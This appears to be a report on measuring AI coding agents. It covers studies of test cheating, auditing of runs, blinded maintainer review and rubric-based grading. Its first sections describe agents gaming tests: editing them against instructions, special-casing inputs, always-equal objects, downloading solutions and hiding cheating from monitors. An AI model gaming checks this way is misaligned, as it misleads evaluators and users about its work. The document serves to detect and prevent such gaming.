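GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks altered in this way, and 54% in a second version that kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote special cases for the test inputs, made an object that counted as equal to any text, or counted the calls to a function so it could return a different answer the second time.

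These agents could read and edit the tests, unlike agents on the ordinary benchmark. Hiding the tests cut the passes to nearly zero but also reduced legitimate performance on the normal tasks. Letting the agent stop and flag the task for a human reduced GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9%.

Every pass on these tasks is a known violation, so Zhong and colleagues could also measure how well a model detects cheating from a transcript. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 caught 86–89% of cases on short programming puzzles, but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one Django task, an agent had to replace two outdated database settings with new ones, but the altered test still required an old setting to take precedence. The agent followed the test and called this "backward compatibility", and the monitoring model accepted that explanation.

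Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four tests that agreed with the specification and one that contradicted it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs and reported the conflict in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them.

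With this design, the agent may think it is repairing a broken assignment. Phan and colleagues make this criticism of ImpossibleBench, whose contradictory tests can lead agents to make repairs and disclose them. Ozer and Nti gave similarly ambiguous instructions, telling the agent to follow the specification but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When they added a sentence giving the specification priority and telling the agent to leave the bad test failing, there was no cheating in 280 further runs.

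Even so, the agents' reports differed in ways that ambiguity doesn't explain. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating runs, while Gemini did so in none of its 120. A maintainer could use Kimi's explanations to find which test to correct. Clear instructions don't always prevent cheating, since GPT-5's 54% cheating rate came under ImpossibleBench's strict instructions.

### What to do with a run that cheated

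Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line tasks, scores a run as zero if an audit flags it. Under the rules announced for its 2.0 leaderboard, submitters must supply transcripts of all passing runs, an AI judge reads them, and submitters can challenge its findings. The organisers rescored some runs by agents from one company, ForgeCode, to zero because the agents had downloaded a solution into their own instruction file. If the submitter cheated, rather than the agent, the organisers take down the whole submission. They removed another company's agent from the leaderboard because its program contained encrypted solutions.

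An agent's score depends on how the scoring rule treats cheating. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. It scores 50% if the cheating runs count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 62.5% (50 out of 80) if you discard them.

The choice mattered far more when METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is the estimated time a human would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

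| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't regard any of these estimates as robust. They differ so much partly because few tasks determine the top of the scale. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks.

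Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate what a model can do, since it might have solved the task without cheating, as Opus 4.8 apparently could on much of SWE-bench Pro. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. If you discard the run, you assume the remaining tasks are typical, which is doubtful if models cheat most on the hard ones. You would learn more by rerunning the task in a sealed environment, when that's practical.

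### Auditing your own runs

The first step is to decide what help to allow and state it in the prompt. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI admits that for one benchmark it had never told models not to look up solutions, and that for another it had banned "any additional information" even though it considered downloading the source code reasonable. It advises stating every rule you intend to enforce and no others.

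The next step is to remove the answers from the environment. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, which means installing any packages the tasks need beforehand. Maco-RL's developers deleted build files, duplicate source directories, installed copies of the project and any history that exposed the fix. You can keep commits from before the bug report if you want agents to use them. Installed tools can also reveal that a fix exists. In one of Cursor's runs, an agent couldn't reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq because the environment contained a newer, fixed copy. The agent inferred that a fix existed and went looking for it.

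The next step is for an auditor to read the transcripts without seeing the test results. CAISI uses several reviewer models, gives them the reference patch and examples of what does and doesn't count, and has them cite the messages where the problem appears. It also gives them the result of the run, because they had trouble determining whether it passed. Including the result helps with detecting grader gaming, but for copying it seems safer to collect the labels before adding the results.

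The auditor should rely mainly on what the agent did. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that in cybersecurity tests, models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in Ozer and Nti's 200 hypothetical dilemmas, but took one in most of its coding runs.

As with patches, people should check samples of both the flagged and the unflagged runs, so that you can correct the auditor's count. Suppose the samples suggest that the auditor catches 60% of copied fixes and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, and it flags 27 runs out of 100. If *c* runs really copied a fix, then 0.6*c* + 0.05(100 − *c*) = 27, so *c* is 40. This improves the total but doesn't identify the 16 copied runs that the auditor missed.

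Published results should include the score under each rule, the number of flagged runs, the network and history settings, and the prompt, so that readers can apply the rule that suits their purpose.

### When looking up the fix is part of the job

One objection is that real developers search for known fixes all the time. If another project has already solved a problem, an agent should find that solution rather than invent a worse one. Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow this, and Phan and colleagues note that retrieving a published solution can serve an ordinary request perfectly well. For a team that maintains an old version of another group's library, finding and adapting a later fix may be most of the work.

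But open access changes what the score means, because the old bugs in a benchmark always have a fix to find, while a new bug usually has no published fix to copy. Opus 4.8 Max's 87.1% measures how well it does when a fix is already available, and its 73.0% is a better guide to how it would do on a bug that nobody has fixed.

If the rules are unclear, the score also depends on how each model interprets them. One model may look up the fix while another does not because it interprets the task as requiring independent work. CAISI points out that this penalises the model that followed the intent of the instructions more closely. A team that needs an agent to fix new bugs could then choose the one that was better at finding existing fixes.

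## Asking maintainers whether they would merge the patch

An agent can fix a bug correctly and honestly and still submit a patch that the project would refuse. It might write out the leap-year rule when the date library already has a helper function for it, or fail to update the documentation to match the new behaviour. Tests rarely detect either problem. The most direct way to find out whether a patch is acceptable is to show it to the project's maintainers and ask if they would merge it.

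### A pilot with 18 tasks

METR, the nonprofit that produced the time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, first tried something like this in August 2025. The pilot is now mostly of historical interest because it tested one old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic harness. In METR's *Research Update*, the agent attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from Hypothesis. These issues had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average to resolve. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

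METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's pull requests and checked each one for five kinds of fault.

| Fault | Failed the tests (11 pull requests) | Passed the tests (4 pull requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
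| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

None of the 15 patches was mergeable as submitted, and each had at least three of the faults. The researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. That is about a third of the time a maintainer took to do the whole task.

Four passing pull requests is a tiny sample, and the people judging them didn't maintain either project. They estimated the repair times by comparing the agent's work with the human version. Still, apart from core functionality, the faults were about as common in the pull requests that passed the tests as in those that failed, so passing gave little information about those faults.

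### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers for *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026). Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from existing runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

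The maintainers read 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 reference patches that their projects had already merged. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub. It told the maintainers that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones.

For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason for not accepting it. They also recorded how long the review took, how long it would have taken them to write the change from scratch, how confident they were, and how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

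Some of the conditions favoured the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common fault among the passing pull requests in the pilot.

### Working out the human baseline

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference patches, which their own projects had already merged, so they would presumably reject some good AI patches too. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accept an agent's patches on 34% of tasks, the agent scores 34 ÷ 68, or 50% of the human baseline.

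On average, the agents' pass rates were 34.9 points higher than their raw acceptance rates and 24.2 points higher than their adjusted ones. You can work back from the two gaps to the approximate averages. If *p* is the pass rate and *m* the raw acceptance rate, then *p − m* = 34.9 and *p − m*/0.68 = 24.2, which gives these figures:

| Measure | Average over the five models |
|---|---|
| Pass rate | about 58% |
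| Acceptance, as % of the human baseline | about 33% |
| Acceptance, raw | about 23% |

A team that sent its agent's patches to these four reviewers could expect about 23 acceptances per 100 tasks, so the raw figure is the one to use for planning. But the reviewers' strictness lowers that figure, and human contributors face the same strictness, so the adjusted figure is better for comparing agents' work with human work.

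The adjustment is itself uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap anywhere from about 16 to 29 points. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers sometimes refuse good patches but never accept bad ones. They accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. If they wrongly accepted one bad patch in ten, the share of good patches would be about 51%. METR reports that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, even after adjusting for noise.

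The baseline is arguably too high for a fair comparison, because the author of a reference patch may have revised it several times in response to reviewers, whereas the agents had one attempt. Maintainers might also have recognised some of the reference patches, since that code is in their projects.

METR also tried a lower threshold, counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. This shrank the raw gap from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so a fair number of the rejected patches were close to mergeable.

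The study's most quoted figure is the 50% time horizon, which METR estimates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on maintainer review. These estimates are less certain than the gaps between test results and maintainers' decisions, because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate. METR also seems to have used the maintainers' raw decisions. If maintainers accept only 68% of finished human work, an agent has to perform close to human level to reach 50%, which lowers the maintainer-based estimate.

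### Why the maintainers refused

METR sorted the refusals by their main reason. The leap-year function can illustrate all three:

- **Core functionality.** The patch doesn't properly fix the issue. `year != 1900` belongs here.
- **Damage to other code.** The patch uses the right rule but also changes a shared date parser, and another feature stops working.
- **Code quality.** The patch works, but it is verbose or ignores the project's conventions, such as by duplicating an existing helper.

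If a maintainer refuses a patch for either of the first two reasons, the tests gave a false pass, at least in that maintainer's opinion. Refusing a patch over code quality doesn't imply a false pass, because the tests never measured quality.

The mix of problems changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had core functionality problems. With Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed and had only quality problems. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. Each refused patch appears under one main reason, so a patch that is both wrong and badly written doesn't add to the quality count.

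Commenting on the study in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul objects that good and bad style are a matter of a maintainer's opinion. That's partly true, and the human baseline accounts for some of it, because the same maintainers judged human patches by the same tastes. But a contributor who wants a change in scikit-learn has to satisfy its maintainers, whether or not their preferences are objectively right. Recording the three kinds of refusal separately lets a team with looser standards ignore the quality refusals and count only the other two kinds.

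### How far the result carries over

In a live project, a patch usually goes through automated checks before anyone reads it. METR couldn't run these checks on such old versions of the code, so maintainers knew only that a patch had passed some automated grader. With working checks, an agent could have fixed formatting errors before a person saw them. But the checks might also have exposed breakages that the maintainers missed.

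A real contributor can also respond to a reviewer's comments. A maintainer who writes "use the existing helper" may get an acceptable patch ten minutes later, but METR's study counts the first version as rejected. METR says its results don't show a limit on what the agents can do, and it expects better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. All the patches came from one harness, which nobody had tuned to these projects' standards.

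Only four maintainers took part, so each one's standards could affect the results a lot. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the study can't show whether the larger gap there comes from a difficult project or a strict reviewer.

METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. That is surprisingly few given how many over-strict tests OpenAI found in the same benchmark, and the 31 patches weren't chosen at random. Still, the assumption can't explain much of the gap. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests credited the median agent with 45 more tasks out of 500, or 9 percentage points. If maintainers accepted 39% of those patches too, the raw acceptance rate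 would rise by less than 4 points.

The maintainers saw several patches for the same issue, which could have made them harsher or more lenient as they went along. METR tested for this and found no sign of either.

### Whether acceptance is improving

The models' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their pass rate. This is only weak evidence that newer models are getting better at passing tests without getting much better at writing acceptable code. The standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

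The raw and adjusted trends together imply that pass rates rose by about 28 points a year and raw acceptance by about 12. If maintainers had accepted 39% of passing patches throughout, raw acceptance would have risen by about 11 points a year (39% of 28). So the slower rise in acceptance is no real sign that passing patches became less acceptable over time.

Entropic Thoughts' reanalysis, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, went further and argued that acceptance hadn't improved at all since early 2025. It compared three descriptions of the five models' acceptance rates: a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and a constant. It tested each description by leaving out one model at a time and predicting that model's rate from the other four. The constant had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the line.

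Their square roots give typical errors of about 11, 11 and 10 percentage points, so the constant predicts only slightly better. With five data points, this kind of test tends to favour the simplest description, because each prediction from a fitted line depends on only four models. The constant also predicted better than the step. Taken literally, that would mean models hadn't improved since mid-2024 either, which contradicts the author's reading of a step up that year. The data are too sparse to show a steady rise, and they don't show that progress stopped.

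Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Are LLMs not getting better?* pointed out that the sample mixes flagship models with cheaper ones, and that it ends before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many of them considered a clear improvement. Entropic Thoughts acknowledged the second point, noting that nobody had measured the newer models as carefully. No direct replication on later models seems to have appeared, and companies now sell models that are several generations newer. Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, has said that even a large gap can close quickly if capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

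The 23% and 33% figures are therefore best read as measuring models from 2024 and 2025. The finding that test results and maintainers' judgments can differ this much will probably stay true for longer, but getting current figures requires a new study.

### What reviewers believe about the author

METR hid the source of each patch, and there is decent evidence that this matters, although the effect varies. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, randomly labelled as written by a junior or senior author, with or without AI. The AI label made no detectable difference to the ratings, but engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labelled as a junior's work.

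Almost all of these engineers used AI themselves, and the label described a person using AI as a tool, not an agent writing the whole patch. Butler and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Gai and colleagues, in which reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated AI-assisted engineers 9% less competent. The difference came entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI.

Surveys, which record what people think they would do, find more reluctance. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents said how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated checks. For refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour), 146 people were less willing if AI had written the change, and 21 were more willing. Practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they were more likely to withhold approval from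 AI-written changes when unsure.

Some maintainers act on such views. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) includes cases where a maintainer closed a pull request and explained only that it looked AI-generated, and many more where the maintainer gave no explanation. A blinded study leaves out reactions to apparent AI authorship, so it can overstate how often such projects would merge an agent's work, though it measures the code itself better.

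Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues report in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review* that Google engineers correctly guessed the author of 76.6% of the ordinary changes they reviewed with the name removed. Most ordinary reviews at Google are for teammates. In a type of review where the system assigns a reviewer at random from a large pool, engineers guessed correctly only 4.6% of the time. METR's maintainers only had to notice that a patch read like AI output, which may well be easier than identifying a person.

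### When maintainers disagree

Even maintainers who know a project well often disagree about the same patch. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) examined 49,694 reviews from the OpenStack and Qt communities. Depending on the project, between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions studied received both positive and negative scores. Projects eventually accepted 71% of the patches whose opposing scores were equally strong.

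Some of these disagreements had nothing to do with the code. Common problems among abandoned patches with strongly opposed scores included release planning and somebody else working on the same fix. Reviewers in a blinded study can't know about these, so such a study has less of this kind of disagreement than a live project.

METR's design can't show how much its maintainers would have disagreed. Scikit-learn had two reviewers, but each patch went to only one. The 32% refusal rate for reference patches could reflect random variation, in which case a different maintainer, or the same one on another day, would refuse a different third. Or today's maintainers might consistently object to certain older patches because the project's standards have risen.

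Having a second maintainer review each patch would show whether refusals are noise or reflect reasons that maintainers share. Suppose two maintainers each accept 68% of the reference patches. If their refusals are independent, they will disagree on 2 × 0.68 × 0.32, or about 44%, of the patches. If they disagree on only 5%, they are mostly refusing the same patches for shared reasons, and calling those refusals noise would be misleading.

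### Running a blinded review

Suppose a team wants to know how often its maintainers would accept an agent's work. It picks 80 recently resolved issues from its project and lets the agent attempt each one in a sealed environment. The agent passes the tests on 50 of them.

The team then mixes these 50 patches with 40 written by people for similar issues. It should use the version each person first submitted for review, because the agent's patches are first drafts too. It runs the usual automated checks on all 90 and gives reviewers the results. It removes names, commit messages and any other text that identifies the author, and picks reviewers who didn't work on the original fixes.

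Reviewers record their decision, the main reason for any refusal, and the minutes they spent. After deciding, they guess whether a person or an agent wrote the patch. If they guess right most of the time, the blinding has failed, and the team should be wary of small differences between human and agent patches.

If the reviewers accept 20 of the agent's 50 passing patches (40%) and 24 of the 40 human first drafts (60%), the agent's passing patches are accepted 67% as often as the human ones. The agent would then have produced an acceptable patch for 25% of all 80 issues, while passing the tests on 62.5%. The team should also send reviewers a few of the 30 failed patches, in case the tests were unfair.

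Two reviewers should independently judge perhaps 20 patches from each group. When they disagree, a third person can decide, but the team should keep the original votes. *SecProbe* (2026), which evaluates security fixes, uses a similar rule with AI judges. If two ratings of a patch differ by more than 20 points out of 100, a human expert reviews the patch, which happened for 41 of 353 patches. Judges can agree and still be wrong, so an expert should also check some of the patches they agree on.

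The recorded review times can change the conclusion. If a review takes 15 minutes and reviewers accept 40% of the patches, the team spends 37.5 minutes on review for each accepted patch. If a maintainer could write each fix in 20 minutes, using the system would waste time unless the refused patches need only small repairs.

The team can add a second arm in which the agent gets the reviewers' comments and one chance to revise. If reviewers then accept 18 of the 30 patches they had refused, the agent's total rises from 20 to 38 out of 50. The human drafts need the same chance to be revised before the team compares the two groups again. The team should report the results before and after revision separately, because the later results partly reflect the reviewers' work.

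*Autonomous Code Review* (2026) uses this before-and-after design on 12 GitHub issues, with AI models as reviewers and hidden tests as the grader. None of the 40 completed runs changed from failing to passing or from passing to failing. Tests can't detect most of what a reviewer asks for, such as clearer names or less duplication, so maintainers should judge the revised patches as well.

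## Writing a rubric that grades more than correctness

Maintainers' reviews are slow, and every new agent needs new ones. With a rubric, maintainers write down their standards once as a list of criteria, which software and language models can then apply to any number of patches.

FrontierCode, a benchmark that the company Cognition released in June 2026, works this way. It has 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). More than 20 developers wrote the tasks and rubrics for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. One reason for the effort was METR's finding that maintainers would refuse many patches that pass the tests.

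The agent gets a short task description and the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, because the agent is supposed to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

### What the criteria check

FrontierCode grades six qualities. The last column shows what each might mean for the leap-year fix.

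| Quality | How FrontierCode checks it | Leap-year example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Adds test files to the repository and runs them | 2000 is a leap year, but 1900 and 2100 aren't |
| Regression safety | Runs a command, which must finish without an error | The library's existing tests still pass |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Runs a command, as above | The build and the formatter report no problems |
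| Test correctness | Runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they must fail | The agent's test for 1900 fails on the old function |
| Scope | Checks which files changed and by how much | Only the date module, its tests and its documentation changed |
| Code quality | A language model compares the diff with a written criterion | The patch uses the library's existing helper function |

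The check on the agent's tests catches tests that could never have detected the bug. If an agent adds only `assert is_leap(2024)`, the test fails the check because it also passes on the old function.

A test can also fail on the old code without detecting the bug. If the fix adds a new function, any test that calls it will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist there. You can read the error message to see why the test failed. You can also run the agent's tests on a deliberately wrong patch. A test that checks only 1900 passes FrontierCode's check, but it would also accept the wrong patch `year != 1900`.

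Ordinary tests are often too rigid for tasks with many valid solutions, like the pylint test that required a function named `get_annotation`. Cognition addresses this with mutagent, a tool that uses a language model to edit the tests or the agent's code until names and similar details match. The tests then run as usual.

This removes some false failures but could add false passes. A model that edits the agent's code might accidentally repair a bug, and one that edits a test might weaken it, as happened when Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen tests. A sensible precaution is to check that the unfixed code and a few known wrong patches still fail the adapted tests.

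Scope checks come in three forms. The first lists files that the agent may change, must not change or must delete. The second limits how many lines or files change, or how much the code grows. The third uses a language model to check, for example, that a change stays inside one function.

A scope limit can penalize a better patch. Suppose the date library also has a function that counts the days in a year, with its own copy of the faulty rule. Most maintainers would prefer a longer patch that fixes both functions to one that fixes only `is_leap`. But if the rubric's author took the size limit from a reference patch that missed the second function, the longer patch would exceed it and fail.

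### Turning the criteria into a score

Each criterion has a weight and is either a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is something a maintainer would insist on before merging. If a patch fails any blocker, it scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets:

*score = (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all criteria)*

Here is an invented rubric for the leap-year fix, applied to two patches. Patch A implements the full calendar rule but adds no test and leaves the documentation out of date. Patch B uses `year != 1900`, adds a test for 1900, and carefully updates the documentation.

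| Criterion | Status | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for 1900, 2000 and 2100 | Blocker | 4 | Yes | No |
| Existing tests pass | Blocker | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| No unrelated files changed | Blocker | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's test fails on the old code | Non-blocker | 2 | No | Yes |
| Documentation is up to date | Non-blocker | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **10** | **70%** | **0%** |

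Patch B meets criteria worth 6 of the 10 points. Without blockers, it would score 60%, only ten percentage points behind a patch that actually fixes the function.

Another option is to pass only work that meets every criterion. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which tests how well agents answer hard questions about a codebase, reports pass rates at a rubric threshold of 1.0. Under that rule, both leap-year patches would fail, and the result wouldn't show that Patch A needs only a test and a sentence of documentation.

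FrontierCode also has a pass rate, the share of patches that clear every blocker. On 30 June, Cognition (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% on the full set of tasks. Failed patches score zero, so if both figures come from the same runs, passing patches scored an average of about 93% (53.8 ÷ 57.6).

Sonnet 5 therefore lost about 42 points to failed blockers and less than 4 to everything else. At least for this model, which criteria blocked a merge mattered far more than the exact weights.

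### When two patches behave alike

Lu and colleagues' main example, from the C++ project jsonschema, shows how hard that choice can be. The agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that adds the prefix `warning:` to a message and prints it to standard error, the output channel for errors and warnings. The agent then has to use the function for every warning in the codebase.

Some warnings run over several lines. In simplified form, one way to print them is this:

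```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Some schemas may stop working.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently did something closer to this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Some schemas may stop working.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is C++'s name for standard error, so both versions print the same text to the same place. But the second works only as long as `LOG_WARNING()` also writes to standard error. If a developer later sends warnings to a log file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will appear on the screen. The maintainer made the first style a blocking requirement, so Opus's version scores zero.

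There is a good case for the blocker, because the task was meant to put all warning output behind one function and Opus left part of it outside. Fixing this now takes a few minutes, but a developer who changes the function in two years may not notice the stray lines.

On the other hand, nothing is broken today. The task description refers to messages of the form `warning: <message>`, and only the first line of a long warning has that prefix, so Opus's reading is defensible. A score of zero also gives its patch the same grade as one that doesn't compile.

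A maintainer would be right to ask for the change before merging, because the task was about where the output goes and the flaw defeats part of that purpose. But a score of zero poorly describes a patch that one review comment could fix. An evaluator can reduce this problem by reporting which blockers failed, so that readers who disagree with one can recalculate the score without it.

The grader can also test for this flaw without asking a model about style. It can temporarily make `LOG_WARNING()` write to a file, trigger a long warning, and check that the file contains the whole message. Opus's version would fail. A third version, which joins the lines into one string before calling `LOG_WARNING()`, would pass, although a model judge given only the first example might reject it.

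### Trying to break the rubric

Cognition has each author attack their own rubric before it enters the benchmark. The author first acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a bad solution. Devin, Cognition's own coding agent, looks for further ways to cheat. In the leap-year rubric, this would soon turn up a patch like this one:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year not in (1900, 2100)
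```

The code passes the tests for 1900, 2000 and 2100 but gets 1800 wrong. The author could respond by testing every year from 1600 to 2400.

Next, the author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference patch and checks that the rubric accepts it. For example, Python's standard library has a leap-year function, so `return calendar.isleap(year)` is a valid fix. A criterion that requires `year % 400` in the diff would reject it.

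The author then writes four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%, to test whether the rubric ranks solutions sensibly, since two working patches can differ in quality. In the leap-year rubric, the blockers carry 7 of the 10 points, so every patch scores either zero or at least 70%. To separate barely acceptable patches from good ones, an author would need to give the non-blockers more weight.

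An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review each task, and most tasks go back for changes more than once. Researchers also solve a random sample of the tasks themselves to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

A small team can copy most of this for its own rubric, though it probably can't spend 40 hours on each task. The two attacks are most worth keeping, because a single bad solution that passes, or a good one that fails, usually shows which criterion to rewrite. Real agents will find shortcuts the author didn't think of, so once the results come in, it also helps to read some of the highest-scoring patches and some that scored zero.

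### Letting a model judge quality

FrontierCode uses a language model to grade qualities such as readability and idiomatic style. The model scores the diff against a written criterion, and the score has to reach a threshold. Lu and colleagues prefer tests wherever a test can settle the question, but adapted tests and some scope checks also depend on a model.

Small error rates matter a lot when a model grades a blocker. Suppose a model grades three blockers in a rubric and wrongly fails a good patch on each one 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 14% of good patches (1 − 0.95³) will score zero.

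Narrow questions make these errors less likely. If the question is "Does every line of a multi-line warning go through `LOG_WARNING()`?", the judge can support its answer by quoting lines from the diff, and a person can check them quickly. With a broad question such as "Is this code idiomatic?", the judge has to guess what the maintainer likes.

Language models used as judges often favour longer answers, and some favour text from their own model family. They may also be swayed by an agent's claims about its work, like the ImpossibleBench monitor that accepted "backward compatibility" as an excuse for breaking the specification. To test whether length or an agent's claims affect the grade, you can add long, confident comments to a patch without changing the code and check whether its grade rises. To test whether judges favour their own model family, you can have judges from different companies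 grade the same patches.

The launch post doesn't report how often FrontierCode's model judges agree with its maintainers, so a team that adopts the method should measure it. A high agreement rate can be misleading. If maintainers find that 90% of patches meet a criterion, a judge that passes every patch will agree with them 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance agreement. It is (*a* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

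Suppose maintainers examine 100 patches and decide that 70 meet a criterion. The judge approves 63 of those 70 and 12 of the other 30.

- The judge and the maintainers agree on 63 + 18 = 81 patches, so *a* is 0.81.
- The judge approves 75% of patches and the maintainers 70%, so *c* is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60.
- Kappa is 0.21 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.53.

This judge passed 12 of the 30 bad patches, so it is weaker than the 81% suggests. It might be good enough for a non-blocker with a small weight, but not for a blocker. Two maintainers should also grade the same patches independently, because a model shouldn't be expected to agree with maintainers more than they agree with each other.

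### The published scores and what changed

At launch, Cognition divided the 150 tasks into nested sets. Extended contains all of them, Main the hardest 100 and Diamond the hardest 50. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond, and Kimi K2.6, the best open model at the time, scored 3.8%.

Those models are now old, but the figures still show how much a headline score depends on the choice of tasks. Because the sets are nested, you can estimate how each model did on each group of 50, assuming its settings stayed the same.

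| Group of 50 tasks | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest (Diamond) | 13% | 4% | 10 |
| Middle (in Main but not Diamond) | 55% | 28% | 27 |
| Easiest (only in Extended) | 87% | 79% | 8 |

The middle group separates the two models best. A team that wants to know whether a cheaper model can handle routine work could use the easiest tasks, on which Kimi was not far behind.

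According to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, version 1.1 added a rule about internet use. Agents may use the internet for legitimate purposes, but a run scores zero if an audit flags it for consulting sources that contain the solution. Terminal-Bench has a similar rule. Epoch AI takes its figures from Cognition's leaderboard, so its page isn't an independent measurement of the models.

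Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on 27 October 2026, changed many of the conditions that determine a score. Compared with version 1.1, the tasks come from 55% more repositories and add security patches and performance improvements. The average reference patch changes 67% more files and 89% more lines, in codebases that are 25% larger. The tasks also have 43% more blockers.

Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. An agent is thorough if it meets requirements that the prompt doesn't state but that it could infer from the instructions and the code. In one of Cognition's examples, the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code, and the agent is supposed to fix the same bug in a closely related part too.

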